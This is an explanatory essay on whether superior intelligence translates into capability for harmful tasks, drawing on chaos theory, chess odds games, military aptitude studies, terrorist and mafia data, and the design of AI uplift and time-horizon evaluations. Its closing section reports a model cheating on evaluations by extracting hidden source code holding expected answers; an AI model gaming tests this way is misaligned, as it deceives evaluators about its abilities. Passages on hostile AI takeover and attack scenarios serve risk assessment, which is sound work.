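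Heninger and Johnson's argument relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days a simulation does worse than a guess based on past records for the same place. If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely gives only ten more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A million times more precision gives 20 more days. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They add that precision can't increase forever, because quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable, and chaos can amplify it to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

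Much remains predictable. A smuggler who wants a dark night can look up the phase of the moon years ahead, but can't get a decent cloud forecast until that week. In many chaotic systems, averages are predictable even when particular events aren't. A burglar can know that most houses on a street are empty on weekday mornings without knowing whether a certain house will be empty on a certain morning next spring. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably.

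Chaos in the brain may also limit how well a better mind can manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic, but nobody knows how far this is true of a whole brain. If it is, even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a particular person would respond in some situations, which would make it hard to manipulate that person precisely over a long period. But much ordinary manipulation doesn't need such precision. A fraudster who writes to a million people needs only a few hundred replies, so it's enough to predict how people respond on average.

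An agent that can act also has less need to predict. No one can predict where a riderless bicycle will end up, but a cyclist stays upright by constantly making small corrections. Chaotic systems are in some ways easy to steer because a slight push can have a large effect, but the agent has to keep watching and pushing. Limits on prediction therefore matter most to an attacker who has to start a plan and leave it alone, and least to one inside a computer network, who sees the result of each action almost at once.

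### Long plans and short ones

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that intelligence helps less with long-range plans than with short, well-defined tasks, because longer plans depend more on things no planner can foresee. They expect AI systems to be much better than people at writing code, for example, but not to outwit humanity with schemes that take decades. They describe their claims as more likely true than false.

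A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance of a surprise that nobody could foresee and that wrecks the plan. A flawless plan then works 90% of the time if it takes one month, but only 8% of the time if it takes two years, however clever the planner is. But clever planners don't stick to a wrecked plan. They choose plans that survive surprises, keep money and alternatives in reserve, and think again when something goes wrong. Chess players similarly put pieces on good squares long before they know how they will use them. In such cases a long plan is a series of short ones, and an agent that is excellent at short tasks might do well at the whole.

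Barak and Edelman also observe that chief executives, whose job is largely long-term planning, don't have the highest IQs. This is weak evidence, because most chief executives are quite intelligent, and companies choose them imperfectly and value their experience as well. Cognitive abilities are also only modestly correlated, so the best planner in a large population is unlikely to have the highest score on some other test. One critic drew the opposite conclusion from chief executives, since companies pay them enormous sums and they often do well after moving to another firm.

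The critic's other objection, which matters more for harmful tasks, is that even if AI systems are superhuman only at short tasks, people will come to depend on them for protection against other AI systems. That protection will be only as good as the systems that provide it. An attacker may not need a long plan for anything less than taking over the world. Stealing a company's files can take days, and it consists mostly of the short, checkable tasks that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best.

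### Playing without a queen

Chess offers an unusual chance to measure how far skill can make up for missing resources. When players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give "odds" by starting without a piece. The Elo formula from the previous section then works in reverse. If a player scores a share s of the points, that player is performing

400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

rating points above the opponent.

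In 2023, titotal, a casual chess player, played the engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. When Stockfish had no queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it had no bishops, the two were about even. When it was missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one. In the games without Stockfish's queen, titotal traded pieces at every opportunity. By the usual piece values, the human starts those games with 39 points of material against 30, and has 27 against 18 once all the bishops and knights are traded. The lead is still nine points, but the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles had compared humanity facing a superintelligence to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win.

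Later results make that reply less reassuring. Stockfish is built to find the best move against an opponent who also finds the best moves, and no move can save a lost position against such an opponent. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing itself, trained versions of it for odds games. These versions exploit human mistakes. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to create chances.

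Two matches at knight odds show how much the training mattered. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary version of Leela and won six games, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, played the specially trained version and won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). More computing wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that searching more positions improved the odds engines only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary engines and got worse. A new search method added about 150 rating points against people online.

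At queen odds, where Leela starts without its queen, a player needs a very high rating to break even in games of a few minutes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that in spring 2025 this took a blitz rating on the website Lichess of 2,767 when Leela had the white pieces and 2,607 when it had black. titotal's blitz rating on the same site was 1,200. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura drew at queen odds in very fast games, but in blitz he lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

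The project then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat an engine that had given up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Many others reached endings only a piece ahead and then failed to win.

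These were fast games, and more time helps the human a lot. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, rated about 200 points below Liang, played eight games at knight odds with an hour each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost at once. He won 4.5–3.5, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament that November in which Leela played 31 slow games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. It scored 71% of the points against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, which by the formula is a performance of 2,321. In blitz at the same odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance was 2,909. Leela's performance was therefore almost 600 points lower when the humans had an hour or two to think, although the two groups of opponents were very different.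 Every human who won in Jerusalem still had to play with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

The engine also needs enough pieces to use its skill. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an online analysis of the engine's results, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess ever, but beat the engine within about 40 minutes when it played without both bishops and both knights. With so few pieces, it could no longer make the position complicated. The analysis's author also thinks the online records overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning get bored and choose smaller odds, and people who face an opponent that moves instantly tend to rush.

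A resource is worth more to someone who knows how to use it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight in chess is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a decent club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Security equipment may be similar. A hospital gains little from an expensive monitoring system if it has nobody to read the alerts.

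### Why chess can mislead

These results are good evidence that a weaker side with more resources can lose, but can win if its resource advantage is large enough. They don't show how large that advantage would have to be outside chess, and there are reasons to think the chess results could overstate or understate it.

Chess may understate what intelligence can do, because its rules don't let a player bring in extra pieces, invent new ones or recruit the opponent's. A real attacker can acquire resources, develop technology and turn people against each other. titotal accepts that these options, along with secret information, would favour the more intelligent side. Chess players also know they have an opponent, but a company can't use its larger staff and budget to stop a break-in it hasn't noticed. And an attacker often needs only one success. titotal lost dozens of games before beating Stockfish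 at rook odds, and that would be a good record for a thief who could keep trying without penalty.

On the other hand, chess overstates the advantage of intelligence because the more intelligent side gets a great deal of practice under rules that never change. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against the Leela odds engines, and the developers used the results to choose better openings. Someone who attacks networks can practice in roughly this way, but someone planning a single physical attack can't. The weaker player in chess also can't call for help or stop the game, and has to move before the clock runs out, whereas defenders can sometimes disconnect a computer and take a week to examine it.

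The gap in resources can also be far larger than a queen in chess. titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and hardware, and opposing it with the world's armed forces. Greater intelligence may be little help at that stage, because it is hard to use intelligence alone to stop a missile already heading for the building that houses the AI's computers.

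## Have more able people been better at dangerous work?

Armies have to decide whom to recruit, so they have reason to find out whether cleverer people fight better. Military service also comes close to a controlled comparison, because soldiers in the same job use the same equipment, learn from the same manuals, and sit the same aptitude test before they enlist. The evidence on criminals and terrorists is harder to interpret, since nobody tests them beforehand or equips them alike.

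### Soldiers with the same equipment

The American test is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers reading, vocabulary and mathematics. Scores are percentiles, so a recruit who scores 60 did at least as well as 60% of a reference group of young people. The services sort scores into categories, with I, II and IIIA making up the top half and IIIB and IV below them. Schooling improves reading and mathematics, so the AFQT doesn't measure intelligence alone. But it doesn't test knowledge of tanks or missiles, so a link between AFQT scores and skill with those weapons isn't true by definition.

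*Are Smart Tankers Better?*, a 1986 article by Barry Scribner and three colleagues, compared 1,131 scores by tank crews on a standard gunnery course. According to Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 review for RAND, crews did better when either the commander or the gunner had a higher score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). Moving the commander from the 20th percentile to the 60th was associated with a gain of about 20%, and the same move for the gunner with a gain of 34%. The analysis controlled for the model of tank, the education and race of both soldiers, how long each had served and held the position, and a change to the course partway through.

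Those figures are uncertain. Kavanagh calls them percentages in one place and percentage points in another, and the coefficients she prints suggest smaller effects. If the crews' scores entered the analysis as logarithms, as the aptitude scores did, the gains are about 18% for the commander and 25% for the gunner. Time in the job mattered much less. By the same calculation, a gunner with ten times as many months in the job would raise the crew's score by only 5 or 6%.

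In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) put 315 operators and trainees of Patriot, a missile system that defends against air attack, through simulated air battles. They adjusted the results for experience, recent training and posting. Their model predicts that an operator in aptitude category I, the highest, will destroy 53 of 78 hostile aircraft, while one in category IV will destroy 42. It also predicts that the sites defended by the category I operator will take 10 hits instead of 14. Going up one category improved performance at least as much as a year's experience.

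Performance also varied a lot among operators with similar aptitude. Operators at the 60th percentile of aptitude destroyed more aircraft than those at the 20th, by a third to a half of a standard deviation, so a random operator from the higher level would outperform a random one from the lower level roughly six times in ten. In one of the four scenarios, a battle involving a whole battalion, aptitude made no clear difference to how well operators protected the sites or conserved missiles.

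The largest differences come from a study of teams. Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, gave groups of three soldiers two jobs on a simulator. They had to get a communications system working within a time limit, and they had to find faults in it. The study covered 84 groups from working units and 240 groups of new graduates from the training course. The table gives the model's predicted chances of success, adjusted for factors such as age and schooling.

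| Average AFQT category of the group | Working units: system running in time | New graduates: system running in time | New graduates: at least one fault found | New graduates: at least four faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 89% | 76% | 97% | 29% |
| II | 80% | 60% | 94% | 17% |
| IIIA | 63% | 40% | 87% | 8% |
| IIIB | 47% | 25% | 78% | 4% |
| IV | 29% | 13% | 61% | 2% |

Experience and aptitude could partly replace each other. New graduates in category II did about as well as working units in category IIIA. Aptitude also mattered more when the job was harder, so testing only the easy version would have made it seem fairly unimportant. Groups in category I were 1.6 times as likely as groups in category IV to find at least one fault, but roughly 14 times as likely to find at least four.

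Each additional high-scoring soldier raised a group's chance of success by about eight percentage points, even if the group already had one. This gives some support to Patel's view that intelligence matters for groups, though a result from three people at a simulator may not hold for a nation.

Other military jobs show smaller effects. Mark Teachout and Martin Pellum (1991), whose work Kavanagh also reviews, gave Air Force personnel hands-on tests in eight specialties, and the higher AFQT group had the better average in all eight. In one specialty, however, the averages differed by only 1.5 points (50.3 and 48.8), with a typical spread of about ten points within each group. Among the most experienced people in that specialty, the lower AFQT group did better, but this may be chance, since that group had only 58 members across all levels of experience.

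Aptitude was not randomly assigned in these studies, so some of the apparent effect may come from better schooling or stronger motivation. Most of the data also come from the 1980s. Still, the results are consistent enough across quite different jobs that it would be surprising if aptitude had no effect. They support the first step in the argument from intelligence to risk, that a more intelligent agent is more capable, but only for people whom an army has already trained, equipped and told what to do.

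### Suicide bombers

Researchers use age and education as proxies for terrorists' ability because terrorist organisations don't publish aptitude scores. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) covers 148 Palestinian bombers who carried out or attempted attacks between September 2000 and August 2005, based mainly on Israeli security reports. About 18% of the bombers had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population.

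According to the security reports, 42 of the 148 were caught. They were younger on average than the rest (18.8 against 22.0), and fewer had gone beyond high school (7% against 23%). In a regression, each additional year of age was associated with a five-percentage-point lower chance of being caught, and higher education with a 16-point lower chance. But "caught" here includes people who panicked or changed their minds, so the comparison reflects willingness as well as competence. The education figure also depends on about three people in the caught group.

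In large cities, educated bombers killed about 1.7 more people than uneducated ones. Benmelech and Berrebi put the difference at roughly four to six, but that range measures how much more education mattered in large cities than in small ones. In small cities, educated bombers killed 2.3 fewer people than uneducated ones, so the difference in large cities is −2.3 + 4.0, or about 1.7. Leaving out the bombers who were caught reduces it to just over one. Education had no clear relationship with the number of people injured.

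Age and education are also poor measures of intelligence. A 25-year-old may be calmer than an 18-year-old without being cleverer, and a degree partly reflects family income and persistence. Benmelech and Berrebi themselves suggest that organisations may treat education as a sign of commitment.

The organisations also chose who did which jobs, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose that able people succeed at 60% of hard jobs and 90% of easy ones, while less able people succeed at 30% and 70%. If a leader gives all the hard jobs to the able people and all the easy ones to the others, the records will show a 60% success rate for the able people and 70% for the rest. Ability will seem to hurt, even though it helps with both kinds of job. If a leader instead saves the safest missions for trusted people, and those people are also the more able ones, ability will look more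 helpful than it is.

Evidence suggests that the bombers were sorted in this way. Each additional year of age was associated with a four-percentage-point higher chance of being sent to a large city, where attacks killed 6.2 people on average, compared with 1.4 elsewhere. Benmelech and Berrebi adjusted for city size and distance to the target, but they accept that assignment could still explain why older and more educated bombers were caught less often. The sorting suggests that the organisers believed ability mattered. They had a strong interest in being right, but they didn't test this belief with experiments.

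### Mobsters

Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni (2016), in *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations*, asked whether schooling paid off in the Italian-American mafia. They took a list of 712 mobsters that the Federal Bureau of Narcotics had compiled by 1960 and looked for them in the 1940 census, which recorded income, schooling and address. They compared the 311 mobsters they could use with neighbours of a similar age.

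The mobsters had about a year less schooling than their neighbours. Within the mafia, however, each additional year was associated with 7.5 to 8.5% more income, only slightly less than the 9 to 10% among the neighbours. *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (University of Essex, 2016) puts the gain at about 16% for men with charges such as fraud, forgery, tax evasion and illegal bookmaking, and much lower for men with charges such as robbery and murder. The paper also cites a study of 230 young people in Rio de Janeiro's drug gangs, which found that income rose with experience but found no clear return to schooling.

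Mobsters have reasons to lie to census officials, and many reported no income. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the value of the men's homes, which are harder to hide, and got similar results. They couldn't separate the effects of schooling from those of ability, because abler children tend to stay in school longer. This is less of a problem for studying intelligence than for studying schooling, but it is still a limitation.

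A bigger problem is that income is a poor measure of harm. Many mobsters also owned legal businesses, such as restaurants, and could earn more by running those well. A clever racketeer may even hurt fewer people than a stupid one if he can collect the same money with fewer beatings. The results suggest that education helps most with crimes that resemble office work, but they don't measure how much damage a more able criminal does.

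Education also affects who becomes a criminal. Campaniello and her co-authors cite several studies which found that reforms that kept children in school longer made them less likely to commit crimes. A population can therefore commit less crime even as education makes its members more capable of it.

### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one from public information. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons before. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could get the bomb.

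National Security Archive (2025) reports that the physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing help but had to avoid secret material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal anything through facial expressions. After about three person-years of work, they finished a design they considered credible without a test.

It isn't certain that the physicists' design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the official report includes a critique by two of the laboratory's own scientists. Their more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they called the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. Censors removed most of the rest of the critique. Wellerstein concludes that there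 is no evidence the design was a success.

Documents that the Archive has published since then suggest that conclusion was too strong. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore who edited the report, told officials at later briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. One of the physicists remembered Frank saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". These judgements came from people who could see the secret calculations, so they are some evidence that the design would have worked. But nobody built the device, and a remark remembered decades later is weak evidence of how powerful it would have been.

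The experiment is a poor test of the effect of intelligence, because the laboratory didn't give the same task to less able physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the much more eminent scientists who built the first bombs, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. This fits Grace's argument about culture, since a few able people could repeat much of a huge project's thinking once others had done it and written it down.

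Even with a perfect design, the physicists could not have built a bomb, because they had no fissile material, which sustains the nuclear chain reaction. The Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, well over half a billion dollars in today's money. Running them would take several hundred people. In the chain model of the previous section, the physicists had raised the chance of a workable design but not the chance of getting the material.

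Cleverness can also be a distraction. They chose the harder of two known designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. According to the critique, this was a logical choice for a scientist, but a government might care more about quick results.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings, trained scientists and members who were willing to kill. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks caused no confirmed deaths. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The cult's leader had hoped to do far more harm.

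Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the cult had found chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones and had struggled to spread either kind effectively. Its strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund, but distorted how members developed them and assessed progress.

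Both programmes had the same leader, source of money and culture, so these can't easily explain why only one killed people. A difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation, although the scientists in charge also had different training. One cult is too little evidence to settle the question. Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the cult's failures, because they came before and alongside its successes. The police did not stop the cult in time, so it could keep trying.

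Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley offers a more general explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. She argues that making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and pass on by working together, and that materials and written instructions are not the main obstacle. A programme therefore needs stable teams, good management and open communication. Secrecy makes all of these harder, because people who can't discuss their work can't learn from each other's mistakes. Even states with large budgets and many able scientists have had disappointing results.

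The same idea appears in the nuclear case, where Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, adding one brilliant scientist to a badly run programme would help much less than the military studies might suggest, because the soldiers in those studies join an organisation that already works. However, her evidence comes from programmes whose members could consult only each other. Laboratory trials can now test whether an AI adviser makes up for some of what they lacked.

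Her explanation is also difficult to separate from others. Programmes that fail often have several faults at once, and historians know more about those that investigators exposed than about any that stayed hidden. She explains persuasively why ability wasn't enough, but her account doesn't show how much less a weaker group of scientists would have achieved with the same management.

### Beyond the human range

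All of these people were within the human range, and the AFQT couldn't have measured anyone who wasn't. An AFQT percentile, like an IQ score, is only a ranking, and the percentile stops just short of 100 however able the person is. Extending the trend in the military results to a superintelligence would therefore require scores higher than the AFQT can give.

The results give some idea of how much room there was for improvement. Working units in category I got the communications system running 89% of the time, so no group, however intelligent, could improve on that by more than 11 percentage points. New graduates in the same category found four or more faults only 29% of the time, which leaves much more room. But we can't tell how much of the possible improvement greater intelligence would bring, because some faults might be impossible for anyone to find in the time allowed.

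Human failures are better evidence about some bottlenecks than about others. However clever they were, the Nth Country physicists would have needed fissile material to build their bomb, and so would any other designer, including a superintelligence, though it might find an easier way to get the material, for instance by deceiving someone who has it. Tacit knowledge is different because the difficulty of acquiring it lies partly in how people learn. An AI that had read every laboratory notebook might need less practice than a person, or it might need more help because it has no hands-on laboratory experience.

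Human abilities also tend to go together. A recruit who reads well and is good at mathematics will probably learn a radio system quickly, which is why the army can use one test for so many jobs. AI systems don't have to follow this pattern. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that these systems combine superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make, an AI with an excellent AFQT score might still fail to get the communications system running, and the only way to find out would be to test it on the simulator.

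## How can the claim be tested on one harmful task?

A fair test of AI systems on a harmful task needs the same equipment for everyone and a clear measure of success, as in the army's tests of radio operators. It also has to be safe. Researchers might want to know, for instance, whether AI systems are better than people at stealing files from company networks.

### The task, its steps and a safe substitute

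The researchers first choose an end point that anyone can check, because "stealing files" is too vague to test. They might build a simulated company network with a marked file on one server, and count an attempt as a success if the file leaves the network within five days without the defenders noticing. Both conditions matter, since an agent that does well in five days may do badly in five hours, and one that gets the file may set off alarms on the way. The researchers should write down the end point before they see any results, because they may otherwise be tempted to pick a measure that supports what they already believed.

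Next, the testers split the task into steps, such as getting into a first machine, finding the right server, reaching it and taking the file out. If nine attempts in ten fail at the same step, that step is probably the bottleneck. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set an intermediate milestone as well as a final criterion for each laboratory task, to distinguish novices who got most of the way from those who barely started.

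Attacking a simulated network is already a proxy task, because no real files are at risk. Cheaper proxies, such as a written question about networks or an exercise on a single machine, let researchers test more people and models but leave out more of the job. Proxies for dangerous biological work have to be further from the real task, since nobody can safely run a full rehearsal.

### Tools, information and time

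The researchers then fix the tools, information and time that each participant gets, which can be difficult. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people and AI systems on computer-based biology problems. For one problem, they gave the people a published paper that described the underlying method, but left the AI systems to find the literature themselves. They think this probably reduced the measured benefit of having an AI, because even the people without one started with the most useful source. Giving the paper only to the people also put the AI systems at a disadvantage when they worked alone.

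The result also depends on whether the test gives the AI and the person equal time, attempts or money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. If both sides get five days, the AI might make ten attempts while a person makes two. If both get the same number of attempts, the test leaves out the AI's speed, which is one of its main advantages. Researchers could also give both sides the same budget, but then the result would change with prices. None of these rules is the correct one, so anyone who claims that AI is "better" has to say which rule the test used.

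### Better than which humans?

Researchers can learn different things by testing people with ordinary tools, people with AI, AI alone and experts with AI. The table gives invented success rates for the network task. It divides people with ordinary tools into novices, experts and teams because the choice of group matters a great deal.

| Who attempts the task | Success rate | Question that the result helps to answer |
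|---|---|---|
| Novice with ordinary tools | 5% | How often could an untrained person do this anyway? |
| Expert with ordinary tools | 40% | How good is one skilled person? |
| Team of experts with ordinary tools | 60% | How good are people when they organise? |
| Novice with AI | 35% | How much uplift does AI give a novice? |
| AI alone | 50% | Does the task still need a person? |
| Expert with AI | 65% | Does an expert still add anything to the AI? |

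Whether the AI is better than humans at this task depends on which humans it is compared with. It succeeds ten times as often as a novice and somewhat more often than an expert, but less often than a team of experts or an expert who has the same AI. Similarly, how much more the AI helps the novice than the expert depends on how uplift is measured. It makes the novice seven times as likely to succeed and the expert about 1.6 times as likely, but the gains in percentage points are similar, at 30 and 25.

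The right comparison depends on the threat. Researchers need to compare novices with and without AI to find out whether it lets more people carry out an attack, and experts with and without AI to find out whether it makes existing criminals more dangerous. An AI acting alone could run as many copies, so a fair opponent might be a whole security department. The last two rows of the table are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about people who have the same AI.

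Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI, AI systems working alone, and experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. But the AI systems often did better alone than the novices did with their help, even though the researchers gave the models no worked examples for most of the questions. The researchers infer that people weren't using the AI as well as they could. Uplift therefore depends partly on people's skill at using AI, and it could rise without any change in the models. Since no experts had AI, we can't tell from the study whether an expert would have improved on the AI's answers.

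The term "expert" also needs a definition. To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually be much faster, so these experts are a weak baseline for ordinary office work. They may be a better baseline for breaking into a network, because an intruder is usually new to the network too.

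Participants' motivation also matters. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to try especially hard, whereas a real thief would have plenty of reason to.

### How many people?

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with ordinary tools, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 10% with AI. They choose a significance level of 5%, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also choose a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people they need in each group is about

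n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.05 and 0.10 this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

so the trial needs about 860 people altogether. Few trials are anywhere near that size. Hong and colleagues found success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, but they had only 77 and 76 people in the two groups. A trial that small would miss a true doubling from 5% to 10% about four times in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5%, the rise would have to be to nearly 20%. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none, though it can make a very large effect unlikely.

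Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by also measuring individual steps, which people complete more often than the whole task. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes only about 95 people in each group. But AI may help people with an early step without helping more of them finish. Researchers can also have each person work both with and without AI, on different problems, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. This keeps differences between people from obscuring the effect of AI, but it works badly if what someone learns from the AI on one problem helps with the next.

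Researchers can collect data on models more easily than on people, because they can run the same model hundreds of times. This gives a precise success rate for that model on that task. But the comparison with people is still uncertain if only a few people were tested, and a single simulated network may be unusually easy.

### Bringing out the model's best

A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because the researchers gave it a confusing prompt, unsuitable tools or too little computing time. Elicitation is the effort to rule out failures caused by the setup. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes problems unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The sets are kept separate because tuning the setup on the test tasks could inflate the model's score.

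Refusals make capability especially hard to measure on harmful tasks. In the longest virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. This is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get from the model, but misleading as a measure of capability, because a model that refuses to help with a dangerous experiment may know exactly how to do it. Researchers who want to measure capability need a version of the model that will attempt the task, or at least a separate count of refusals.

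Even after careful elicitation, a model's score is only a lower limit on what it can do, because someone may later build a better harness. Human scores are also lower limits, since people might improve with a week's training, but researchers seldom put as much effort into getting the best performance from their human baseline.

### Half the time, or four times in five

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that many people now use to track AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. It isn't the length of time for which the AI can work. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

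P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that the expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success. Putting both figures into the formula gives a b of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take an expert eight hours, and that its horizon for 99% success would be around 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks.

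Whether a 50% or 80% success rate matters more for a harmful task depends on the consequences of failure and on whether another attempt might succeed. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could raise its completion rate on these tasks from about half to about two-thirds. The remaining third would probably need a better model or a different approach.

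The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

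The human times are uncertain. METR generally averages the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out those who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the averages suggest. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Witkin objects more fundamentally, in *Against the METR graph*, that the human sample is very small and biased. A biased sample can put every horizon too high or too low and still rank two models correctly, and a test of the claim about intelligence mostly needs that ranking. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people.

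These horizons come mainly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar trends across domains but very different horizons, so a model's horizon on software tasks can't be used to predict how long a laboratory task it could manage.

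### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The scoring rule alone therefore changed the estimate more than twentyfold. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

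Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a fault. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

When an agent uses a trick to pass a test of a harmful task, researchers can ask whether the same trick would have worked outside the test. If the agent gets into the simulated network through a weakness its builders never intended, it may have shown the skill being tested, because real networks have unintended weaknesses too. If it reads the answer from the scoring program, it has shown some skill at breaking into scoring programs, but this wouldn't get it a real company's files, which aren't kept there. Someone has to read the records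 of the attempts to tell these cases apart. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then check them.

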